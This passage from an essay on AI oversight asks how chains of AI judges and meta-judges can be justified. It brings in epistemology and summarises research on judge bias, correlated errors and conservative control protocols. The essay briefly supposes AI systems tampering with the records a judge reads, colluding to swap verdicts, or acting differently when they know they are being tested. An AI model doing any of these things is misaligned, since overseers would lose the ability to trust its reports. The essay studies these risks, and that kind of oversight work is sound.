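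A meta-judge can also help to train the judge. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one and less likely to produce the other. Here the outputs are verdicts with their reasoning, so the judge learns to write the kind of verdicts the meta-judge prefers. Trivedi and colleagues built these pairs in three ways: from scores known to be correct, from a meta-judge's preferences, and from a majority vote among the judge's own verdicts. Only the known scores add outside information about which verdict is right.

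### One model as actor, judge and meta-judge

The best-known example is *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, who used a single small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for every role. They first trained it to judge, using answers that people had ranked. One round then went like this:

1. As the actor, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. As the judge, it scores every answer out of five, eleven times over, and the system averages the scores.
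3. The system pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. Because the judge favours long answers, it takes the shortest answer from the top group and the longest from the bottom group.
4. For each prompt, the system finds the answer on which the judge's eleven scores vary most. As the meta-judge, the model compares the eleven verdicts on that answer two at a time, seeing each pair in both orders.
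5. The system turns the results into Elo ratings and pairs the highest-rated verdict with the lowest.
6. DPO trains the model on both sets of pairs, and the next round starts with the new model.

There were four rounds, but only the first two trained the judge. The last two trained only the actor.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. A version of GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score was the model's win rate, corrected for length. It rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, even though the model was small and the method used little human data. A rival method, which used a separate reward model trained on a large amount of human and GPT-4 data, reached 38.8%.

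The meta-judge accounts for only about 4 points of the 16.5-point gain. When Wu and colleagues trained only the actor, with the model still judging its own answers, the win rate reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult questions, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

It is less clear that the judge improved. Wu and colleagues had each version of the judge pick the best and worst of seven answers, then asked GPT-4 whether it agreed. Agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but it also reached 64.4% without the meta-judge. On pairs that GPT-4 had already labelled, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% without the meta-judge and 50% for guessing. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

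Meanwhile, the meta-judge became biased towards higher scores. When two verdicts gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever verdict it read first. Wu and colleagues had corrected for the order, but they say this bias persisted and held back further improvement in the third round. There was no evaluator above the meta-judge to catch these biases. The researchers found them by counting how often it preferred each kind of verdict.

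### Which answer meta-judging relies on

Meta-judging looks infinitist because a meta-judge could always have another judge above it. But actual systems stop after a level or two and accept the top verdict as it stands. Their designers can't appeal to fading to justify stopping there, either. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, an evaluator one level up still has 70% of its influence and an evaluator two levels up has 49%, so the quality of the top evaluator matters a great deal.

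Meta-Rewarding also fits badly with Klein's rule against repeating reasons. The model may detect something as meta-judge that it missed as judge, since its eleven scores for one answer can differ. But it has the same sources of information in both roles. Rewarding it for preferring its own better-looking verdicts is closer to the consistency training that Wen and colleagues studied than to a search for new reasons, and so closer to coherentism.

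Silva and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. They are fairly optimistic about meta-judges but think that stacking several layers of language models has limited value, because the models share similar biases and meta-judging mostly checks "internal consistency rather than truth". They base this view on a small literature rather than an experiment with many layers. Their view fits what happened in Meta-Rewarding, where the meta-judge came to reward high scores whether or not they were deserved. It applies less well to systems that train on known scores or whose meta-judge can run the code.

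The reasons to believe Meta-Rewarding worked come from outside the loop. People ranked the answers that first taught the model to judge, and GPT-4 preferred the final model's answers. If we trust GPT-4 because its verdicts tend to match people's, the chain stops at human preferences, as a foundationalist would expect.

The bank could come closer to Klein's infinitism by answering each new doubt with a new kind of evidence. A second model might read the code, and if someone questioned its reading, the bank could run test transfers. If someone questioned the choice of transfers, a statistician could examine how the testers had chosen them. Each step could contradict earlier ones, and no verdict would be permanently exempt from challenge.

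The bank would still have to stop somewhere before launching the program. Klein accepts this. He says that a legitimate question calls for an answer, but further questions become frivolous once investigating them would add very little warrant. He leaves open how many reasons are enough, so someone at the bank who wanted to stop at the first model's report could claim to have given enough reasons already.

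## Stopping where doubt runs out: default trust and mixed views

Klein does not settle which questions about a verdict deserve an answer. Some philosophers think settling this would end the regress, because a doubt needs grounds just as a belief does. On their view, the chain of evaluators can stop where nobody has a specific reason to continue it.

### Hinges

Wittgenstein developed this idea in his last notebooks, which his editors published as *On Certainty*. He wrote that we check the story of Napoleon, but not whether every report about him is a forgery. We can raise questions only because we exempt some things from doubt, and those things are "like hinges" on which the questions turn. He also asked whether a multiplication would be any more certain if twenty people checked it. WordDisk's *On Certainty*, an encyclopedia article, raises the question of whether the extra checks would test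 the calculation or the sobriety of the person who did it.

In a passage that Wright (2014) quotes in *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, Wittgenstein says that any investigation needs some things to stay put, as a door needs its hinges. Our lack of time to investigate everything is therefore not the only reason we rely on assumptions.

Moyal-Sharrock, in *Animal in Epistemology*, argues that hinges put a logical stop to the regress. She reads them as unreflective ways of acting, such as reaching for a cup without wondering whether it exists. They look like beliefs only when a philosopher writes them down. A way of acting is neither true nor false, so it makes no sense to ask for evidence that it is true.

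An AI judge's reliability is hard to see as a hinge of this kind. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard explain in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* that if someone sincerely doubted a hinge, we would look for a cause, such as a bump on the head, rather than a reason. But a person can reasonably doubt a language model's opinion of 10,000 lines of code.

On Michael Williams's more flexible view, hinges change with the context. The bank's testers take for granted that the computer is running the version of the program they loaded, but they might check that first if they were investigating a break-in. Pritchard objects that this makes hinges look optional, whereas Wittgenstein's point was that something has to stay fixed. *Universal Hinges and the Bounds of Sense* (Fortney, 2019) discusses a different worry, held by Williams and Annalisa Coliva, that hinges make poor foundations because people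 don't all share the same ones. Moyal-Sharrock replies that some hinges are universal, but the testers' assumption clearly isn't one of them.

Wittgenstein compared what we take for granted to a river-bed, partly hard rock and partly sand that washes away. Grayling, in *Wittgenstein on Scepticism and Certainty*, thinks such passages may undermine the rest of Wittgenstein's book. But they are quite helpful for an oversight scheme, because they allow the bank to rely on something today and investigate it next year.

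Wright defends a kind of warrant that needs no evidence. Roughly, I may take for granted something my inquiry presupposes if I have no reason to think it false and could justify it only by relying on presuppositions that are no more secure. This warrant may cover the existence of the external world. It doesn't cover the bank's judge, because the bank can test the judge against account balances, which are more secure than the judge's opinion.

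### Default and challenge

Williams's main answer to the regress compares justification to a trial. Some legal systems treat the accused as guilty until proved innocent, while others presume innocence and make the accuser produce evidence. He thinks we should treat beliefs the second way. *Trading one Kind of Dogmatism for Another* (Cíntora and Ornelas, 2013) quotes him as allowing two main sorts of challenge: evidence that the claim is false, or grounds for suspecting that the speaker reached it in an unreliable or irresponsible way.

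A sceptic such as Sextus can keep asking "how do you know?" without ever giving a reason for doubt. Williams thinks the regress depends on always requiring evidence from the speaker but never from the challenger. If challengers must also give reasons, the questions stop when they have no reasons left.

Cíntora and Ornelas find the unequal treatment natural, since the speaker is the one claiming to know something. They argue that moving the burden of proof to the other side doesn't make the claim better supported, and that default entitlements are "a euphemism for unjustified dogma". Williams can reply that he distinguishes believing responsibly from having adequate grounds, which for him roughly means using a reliable method. Someone who meets every reasonable challenge has believed responsibly but may still be wrong.

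I think the objection is stronger against evaluators than against ordinary beliefs. Courts presume innocence largely because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug regulators do the opposite and require the manufacturer to show that a new medicine works. Williams's comparison doesn't establish whether a new banking program is more like a defendant or a new medicine.

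Default trust also works only if somebody would notice an error. When a newspaper prints the wrong football score, thousands of readers who were at the match can notice. But if the bank's model misses a fault in code that nobody reads, nobody will challenge it until money disappears.

### The crossword

Susan Haack rejects the choice between foundationalism and coherentism. In Partisan Review (1995), she argues that foundationalists can't find beliefs that are justified by experience alone and rich enough to support all the others. Coherentists, she says, give experience no role in justification. She calls her own view foundherentism and models it on a crossword, in which the clues correspond to experience and the entries already filled in correspond to a person's other beliefs.

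How much confidence an entry deserves depends on three things:

- how well it fits its clue and the entries that cross it;
- how secure those crossing entries are without its help;
- how much of the crossword the solver has completed.

Suppose one model reports that the bank's program pays no interest on 29 February. An account that earned nothing that day is a clue, and a second model's finding that the calendar function returns no value for that date is a crossing entry. The two findings can support each other without a vicious circle if the second model examined the function itself. If it inferred the fault from the first report, the second condition rules out this mutual support.

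The crossword describes real investigations better than a chain does, and it explains why a few account balances can matter so much to a large set of reports. But a foundationalist could accept most of it by saying that experience provides the basic support and coherence adds more. Haack also separates criteria for good evidence from guidelines for conducting an inquiry, and her crossword is for judging evidence. It helps the bank see how well supported a verdict is, but not decide whether to pay for another reviewer.

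### Guards who watch one another

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the practical question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007). The title echoes the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards whom a husband set over his wife. Hurwicz saw the difficulty that second-level guardians would need third-level ones, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

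Hurwicz describes several ways to end the regress. Some rules can be enforced without a human guard, as when a parking-lot exit slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way. Some guardians, whom he calls intervenors, are honest by conviction and have the power to discipline others. In a democracy, voters can be the final guardians. If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors ignore it, voters can remove the supervisors, even though the police also guard the voters.

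He also imagines a circle of three guards. One of them protects the treasure, and each watches one of the others, so that every guard is watched. He says the circle works if watching makes the guards truthful, which is a large assumption. Suppose each guard is honest only because another would report him. If all three are honest, none of them gains by cheating, but if all three take bribes and ignore one another's, none gains much by becoming honest. Hurwicz similarly says that a normally law-abiding person may find no advantage in obeying the law if everyone else is breaking it.

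The voters avoid this problem because corruption harms them, which gives them a reason to act and some evidence that something is wrong. The bank's customers are in much the same position when money leaves their accounts. In another of Hurwicz's examples, senior officials who wanted promotion set up a sting operation against bribe-takers. Leike's planted flaws work like a sting operation for evaluators, but they test both whether a judge can find a fault and whether it will report one.

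Hurwicz warns that the rules of a game do not enforce themselves. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. It normally covers only legal moves, and a player may do better with an illegal one. The theorems about debate have the same limitation. They show which arguments win under the rules, but an AI system with access to the bank's computers might alter the record that the judge reads.

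### Looking for reasons to doubt

A bank that trusts its model by default can still look for reasons to doubt it. The simplest way is to audit a random sample. If trusted staff thoroughly check 300 of the model's reports and find 24 wrong, the error rate is about 8%, give or take 3 percentage points. The model can't prepare for the audit if it can't predict which reports the staff will choose. The audit also produces the kind of specific challenge Williams requires, including some nobody would otherwise have thought of.

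Escalation sends only doubtful cases to a better evaluator. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites work by Jung and colleagues in which weaker judges that lack confidence in a case pass it to stronger ones. This saves money, but a confidently wrong judge never passes the case on.

The bank can use a small set of trusted labels to check how reliable a judge's confident verdicts are. Suppose it has 400 programs with known verdicts and decides in advance to accept only verdicts that the judge gives with at least 90% confidence, sending the rest to a person. The judge reaches that confidence on 300 of the programs and gets three of them wrong. The bank can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.6% of such verdicts are wrong, as long as new programs come from the same mix as the 400.

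*Calibrating Conservatism* has a different method, which adjusts to feedback while an agent works and doesn't need future cases to resemble past ones. At each step:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score, U. One of them is a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, also score every action.
3. The system adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the fallback. The total is the action's penalty, Δ.
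4. The system chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ, where λ is the current level of caution.
5. It observes the loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α). Here α is the target loss rate and η sets the size of the adjustment.

With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the increase from one harmful action, which corresponds to a rate of one harmful action in 20.

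The theorem guarantees that the average loss will exceed α by at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to the number of actions taken. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires the following:

- The fallback is always available and never causes any loss.
- For every other action, at least one overseer gives a score different from the one it gives the fallback.
- The possible situations and actions are finite in number.
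- The system sees the true loss after every action.
- λ doesn't start too high. Starting at zero is always acceptable.

The guarantee holds even if the overseers are wrong. If they are poor, though, λ may have to rise until the system does little except fall back, which makes the agent less useful. The bank's trust would therefore depend much less on the panel of overseers than on the observed losses and on the fallback being harmless. For a bank, the fallback may not be harmless, because keeping the old program can lose money too.

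In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate vulnerability. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers each saw the patch and four random files.

| Setting | Selected patches with a vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
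| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at the 5% setting it solved only slightly more problems than the fallback alone. The researchers also knew the true loss in every case, because they had arranged for the vulnerabilities.

The theorem has versions for delayed feedback and for random errors that average out to zero. Errors that always go the same way are more serious. If whoever records the losses misses three of every eight, the system can hold recorded losses at 5% while true losses run at 8%. *Calibrating Conservatism* acknowledges that true labels are often sparse or come from another fallible judge, and that a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

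### When another review costs more than it saves

The bank can calculate the point where Klein's further questions become frivolous, because another reviewer is worth adding only if the loss that reviewer prevents is greater than what the reviewer costs.

Suppose 8% of the AI reports at a company's New York office are wrong, each wrong report costs the company $10,000, and a review costs $100. Each reviewer catches half the remaining errors. The first review lowers the error rate from 8% to 4%, which saves an average of $400 per report. The second saves $200. The third saves $100, so it only breaks even, and a fourth would lose money.

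Now suppose that three of the eight percentage points are errors that no reviewer can see. Reviews can reduce only the other five:

| Reviews | Still wrong, if reviewers can see every error | Saved by the latest review | Still wrong, if 3 points are invisible | Saved by the latest review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | | 8% | |
| 1 | 4% | $400 | 5.5% | $250 |
| 2 | 2% | $200 | 4.25% | $125 |
| 3 | 1% | $100 | 3.63% | $62.50 |

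Two reviews are still worth buying, but they leave 4.25% of the reports wrong, more than twice what the bank expects. The bank can't learn this from the reviewers' verdicts, because the first reviewer catches 2.5 errors per 100 reports and the second catches 1.25, exactly as they would if only 5% of the reports had been wrong and every error were visible. To learn that the true figure was 8%, the bank needs other evidence, such as a record of its customers' losses.

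The rule also helps decide when a different kind of check is worth paying for. After two reviews, a third reviewer of the same kind saves $62.50. A test that could catch half of all the remaining errors, including the invisible ones, would save $212.50, so the bank should be willing to pay over three times as much for it.

This is a financial reason for stopping, and Wittgenstein said hinges do not rest on reasons of that kind. It is legitimate, but it depends on knowing the error rate, the catch rate and the cost of a mistake. If a single error could close the bank, the average loss per report is a poor guide.

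### A trickle of tests

A researcher who designs markets for AI mathematicians has suggested a way to anchor evaluators that mostly judge one another. Agents would publish evidence and arguments, rate one another's contributions, and earn rewards that depend on the ratings. If the rewards depended only on these ratings, the agents could all replace the truth with the same distortion of it. For example, they could swap "sound" and "faulty" in every report and still agree perfectly. The researcher proposes making a small share of the claims testable and letting the results affect the rewards. The researcher expects this to rule out such false agreements but has not yet tested it, even on artificial data.

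The idea fits Haack's crossword analogy well, with the tests as clues. A few tests should easily defeat a wholesale swap, because every tested claim would come out wrong. Subtler collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose a false claim earns an agent one point and the bank tests one claim in 100 at random. Lying then loses the agent points on average only if the penalty for getting caught is over 100 points.

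The agents must also be unable to tell which claims the bank might test. They could easily guess that it can check whether a transfer balances this week, but not whether a design will be easy to maintain in ten years. They could then be honest about transfers and agree on whatever suits them about designs. Markets reduce this problem by letting people profit now from predicting a later result, but this only works if a result eventually arrives, and in philosophy, for instance, it may never arrive.

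Human science has the same weakness, and some researchers think it works mainly because many scientists care about the truth, not because peer review rewards it. These scientists are what Hurwicz called intervenors. A large part of the bank's purpose is to find out whether an AI evaluator could be one.

### Trust without a long record

The main objection to default trust in AI evaluators is that a model released last month has no track record. We rely on our eyes, thermometers and human auditors after long experience of when they fail.

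Williams could answer that default trust needs no history, since trust that had to be earned would not be a default. But this doesn't help the bank much, because model judges' known biases are already a specific reason to suspect their verdicts. By Williams's own standard, the bank should answer that challenge before relying on those verdicts.

A better reply is that a model can build a track record quickly. It can judge 10,000 old programs in a few days, more than a human reviewer might judge in a career. But the record covers only programs whose faults someone has since found. The bank also has to decide how much of the record carries over when the developer releases a new version of the model.

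Scientists constantly use results they can't check. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks they can do so because they trust colleagues whom the community can hold responsible. Nobody can hold a model responsible, so on her view people can only rely on it rather than trust it, which calls for closer scrutiny and lower stakes.

One response is that people can trust something that isn't a moral agent if it does the same job. On this argument, people may delegate judgement to an AI agent without first verifying that it is fully aligned, provided that it can handle cases the rules leave open, it behaves predictably in unusual cases, and people can find and correct its mistakes. The argument is mainly about deciding what counts as a fault, which has no independent answer key, and less about finding faults once someone has defined them. For example, the bank might let a model decide whether a penny's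 difference in rounding matters if staff could review and reverse its decisions.

These conditions seem reasonable, and they require less than a complete certificate of reliability. But someone still has to show that the model meets them, and a good record is evidence of predictability only if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often said it was being tested. Apollo had found no serious misbehaviour but did not think it could learn much from that without substantial further experiments.

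## Evidence on whether a further evaluator adds anything

The bank's calculations about paying for another review assumed that each reviewer catches half of the remaining visible errors. That is realistic only if a new reviewer can do something the earlier ones couldn't. Judging might get easier at each level, so that someone who can't review code can still review a review. Or new evaluators might make different mistakes from earlier ones, so that each catches some of what the others missed.

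### Critiques of critiques

Most oversight schemes assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) extend this assumption to critiques in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They hypothesize that checking a critique is easier than writing one, that checking that check is easier still, and so on. They compare this to a company in which managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments without going into the details.

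They first tested the idea with people judging people:

1. Two people answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning.
2. Two critics read the question and both answers, and each gives an answer with reasons.
3. Two second-level critics read all of this and answer again.
4. A third-level critic reads everything so far and gives a final answer.

The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and the researchers assigned them to levels at random. Each test had 64 questions, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at each level. Two of the five tests went up to the third level:

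| Who gives the verdict | School maths | English reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person answering | 66.3% | 49.1% |
| A critic | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| A second-level critic | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| A third-level critic | 93.8% | 67.2% |
| Vote among seven answers | 85.9% | 57.0% |
| Vote among five critics | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Vote among three second-level critics | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Each of the three votes took about as much work as one third-level critique, counting everything the voters had to read. On maths, the third level scored 94% and a vote among first answers scored 86%, so extra work doesn't fully explain the higher accuracy. People were also more confident at higher levels, and faster on the English test, though not noticeably faster on maths.

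The gains are smaller when compared with votes among critics. On maths, the third-level critic beat a vote among three second-level critics by fewer than two questions out of 64. All five tests included a second-level critic, which gained 0, 0.2, 1.0, 2.6 and 4.0 percentage points over a vote among first-level critics at equal effort. The first critique clearly helps, but there is only weak evidence that a second one helps more than an extra vote.

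It is also unclear whether the higher-level critics were only evaluating the level below. A third-level critic could see the original question and six earlier attempts at it, so she could solve the problem herself, using whatever looked useful. A meta-judge that sees the bank's program is in a similar position, but one that sees only a report is not.

### People judging AI

Wen and colleagues then had models write the answers and the lower-level critiques, while a person gave only the final verdict. They used harder questions, on which the models did better than the participants did unaided. The models, two sizes of Qwen2.5, are now old.

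| Test and model | Model's answers | Person unaided | Person as critic | As second-level critic | As third-level critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The first critique again helped. In all four settings, people who read two of the model's answers did better than the model, even though people working alone did worse. That is encouraging for any scheme in which a weaker evaluator supervises a stronger system.

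Further levels made no consistent difference. Compared with the second level, people at the third got one, three and two fewer questions right in three settings and five more right in the fourth. These differences are small and may be noise, but they don't show the steady improvement that the hypothesis predicts. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. On the English test with the smaller model, people were most confident at the third level, where they were less accurate than at the second.

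One possible reason for the difference from the first experiment is that a single model wrote all the lower levels. The second round of critiques therefore came from the same source as the first and may have added little for the person to use. In the first experiment, where people judged people, a new critic could read the work of several people with different strengths.

### Models judging themselves

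When models filled every role, it was usually hard to improve on the first answers with critiques at any level. Wen and colleagues looked more closely at questions that a model sometimes got right, but less than 70% of the time. On competition maths, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% for first answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% over three levels of critique. Gemma 2 9B improved much more on questions about common misconceptions, from 24.7% to 40.0% at the first level, but fell to 34.7% at the second and reached 37.3% at the third.

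When one of the critic's two inputs was right and the other wrong, Gemma and Qwen each gave the right answer between 42% and 56% of the time. When both inputs were wrong, Gemma found the right answer 13.6% of the time at the first level, but only 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. Qwen found it no more than 2% of the time at any level.

Part of Gemma's decline may be due to harder questions at the higher levels, since questions on which two critics are both wrong are probably harder than questions on which two first answers are both wrong. But Gemma also became more likely to keep the right answer when both inputs were right, going from 64.3% to 89.8% and then 92.8%. We would expect both trends if Gemma increasingly adopted whatever answer its inputs agreed on.

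This is a problem for an infinitist who wants to build the chain from copies of one model, because infinitism requires a new reason at every step and these critics mostly repeated the verdict below them. In the infinitist formula, the effect of one end of a chain fades only if a verdict can be right when the one it depends on is wrong. Qwen was right about 97% to 99% of the time after two right inputs and 1% to 2% of the time after two wrong ones. If those figures held at every level and the inputs always agreed, about three quarters of the effect of a wrong start would remain after ten levels.

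The experiments with people are more favourable to infinitism, because people did seem to find new reasons for two or three levels, but experiments this short cannot show that they would keep finding them. A foundationalist can also accept the result, since a few rounds of criticism may be a good way to reach a verdict worth stopping at.

### Measuring shared errors

The other way a further evaluator could help is by making different mistakes. The raw rate of agreement doesn't measure this, because good evaluators agree often just by being right. Suppose two models are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. A standard measure of similarity is therefore

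(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models agree on 91% of the questions, this gives 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure into CAPA, which also takes account of the probability each model assigns to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

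They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. So as the bank's models improve and their errors get harder for people to spot, a second model may also become less likely to spot them.

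Judges also favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Keeping a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to remove this bias, since a different model may share its preferences.

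Their work suggests that weak evaluators can still be useful. When a small model's labels trained a larger one, the larger model tended to gain more on tasks where the two were less alike. The small model also got some questions right that the larger one got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the larger model answered 42% of these questions correctly, so it had apparently learned something from a generally weaker teacher. These are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to others without also changing its ability.

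### How many votes a panel is worth

If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, statisticians often treat them as equivalent to

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. On this formula, adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above about 2.6.

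The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, though the bank would need an answer key to identify that member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, only about 1 in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

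Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same tasks. The comparison may favor people, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. Models that all applied a slightly different standard for what counts as a contradiction would be marked wrong together. But the nine models were worth only 2.0 votes on a second task with more definite answers, so the way right answers were chosen can't fully explain the gap between people and models.

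Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 pairs of responses, where the judge has to pick the better one:

| Panel | Average member right | Error correlation | Independent votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
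| All six of these stronger models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from three companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five weak judges to the six strong ones doubled the number of independent votes. The mixed panel was still less accurate than the three strongest judges alone. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% versus 68.0%). Diversity therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge's errors can differ from those of other judges simply because it makes more of them.

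Another reason for caution about the strongest judges is that mistakes in the answer key can make their errors look correlated. If 5% of the key's entries were wrong, three perfect judges would each score 95%, and their errors would appear perfectly correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key barely changed the correlation in their main panel, but those judges were weak and made many errors of their own. Mistakes in the key could matter much more for judges that are right 92% of the time.

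*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that a specialised judge had made with high confidence and looked at how three language models had judged the same items. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. One explanation is that the criterion's wording pointed clearly to one answer and the human label gave another. A bank whose evaluators all disagree with its answer key should probably recheck the key before replacing the evaluators.

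### Asking the same judge again

The easiest further evaluator to add is the same model, asked again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated verdicts by Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five verdicts whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones.

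The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example is weaker evidence than it appears, because the choice was between two responses, and a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse with more independent votes, falling to about 43% with five. The results across all the juries of one repeated judge are better evidence. On this benchmark, a prediction that assumed independence was typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for one that allowed for correlation.

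Yang and colleagues also had pairs of models debate their verdicts. Pairing the smallest model with a much stronger one raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points. But the software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for response A and kept no record of how often this happened. The gain may therefore have come from the second evaluator correcting bad judgements or merely replacing unreadable ones.

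A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. Two of the models gave nearly the same verdicts every time but clearly favoured a response because of its position. The study measured how well each judge matched the answer key and how stable it was, but not whether different judges erred on the same items.

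Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a benchmark that compares chatbot replies and twentieth on one that tests correctness. If the bank picks its second evaluator for a good record on chatbot replies, it may get one of the worst for code.

### When agreement does help

Some results favour panels. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports that agreement between independently trained models can pick the right answer to a reasoning problem better than a trained reward model. Each model solves the problem once, and the system measures how far their final answers agree. This fits the witness model, in which agreement is strong evidence when there are many ways to be wrong.

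Choosing judges to suit each item may also help. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that does this and reports that it beat both fixed panels and the best single judge. The best single judge changed from task to task, so choosing between judges could improve results. Choosing well still requires some record of which judges are right about which items.

The judges on a panel can also all be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, and adding judges did not bring the verdict closer to the clinicians' view. Requiring a unanimous verdict looked better than a majority vote, but the comparison covered only 50 items and the clinicians agreed only moderately with each other. For panels whose judges miss the same false claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) suggests checking the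 riskiest approvals against sources, so that the panel's main job is to decide when to look for outside evidence.

### Biased meta-judges and shared verdicts

Meta-judges might escape these problems if they could recognise a biased verdict. Silva and colleagues describe one of the first systematic tests of this, by Ma and colleagues. It covered position bias, length bias, the effect of step-by-step reasoning, and the bandwagon effect, a tendency to follow what others supposedly think. The meta-judges resisted bias about as well as a single judge did, and modestly better on position. Resistance to bias is therefore hard to use as a justification for the cost of an extra level.

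Evaluators might also become more alike if they see one another's verdicts. Gemma seemed to follow its inputs when they agreed, and a model shown what another has approved might do the same. A shared record of past verdicts could then lead otherwise independent evaluators to repeat the mistakes of the most careless one. But hiding earlier verdicts has a drawback, because Wen and colleagues' critics improved by reading earlier work. The bank might ask each evaluator for a verdict first and show it the others' reasons afterwards.

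### Judging research without an answer key

Most of these measurements depend on an answer key, which the bank often won't have. Models' judgments also match people's less closely on more subjective questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how often five models agreed with people and how often people agreed with one another when judging answers about culture. The models' agreement with people was 88% of the agreement among people for a factual quality, but only 58% and 66% for two more subjective qualities.

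Research proposals are particularly hard to evaluate because nobody can know for certain which of two rejected ideas would have worked better. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores if they wished. The benchmark kept 92 pairs, using only judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%.

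With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the result doesn't firmly show that Fable 5 was better than guessing.

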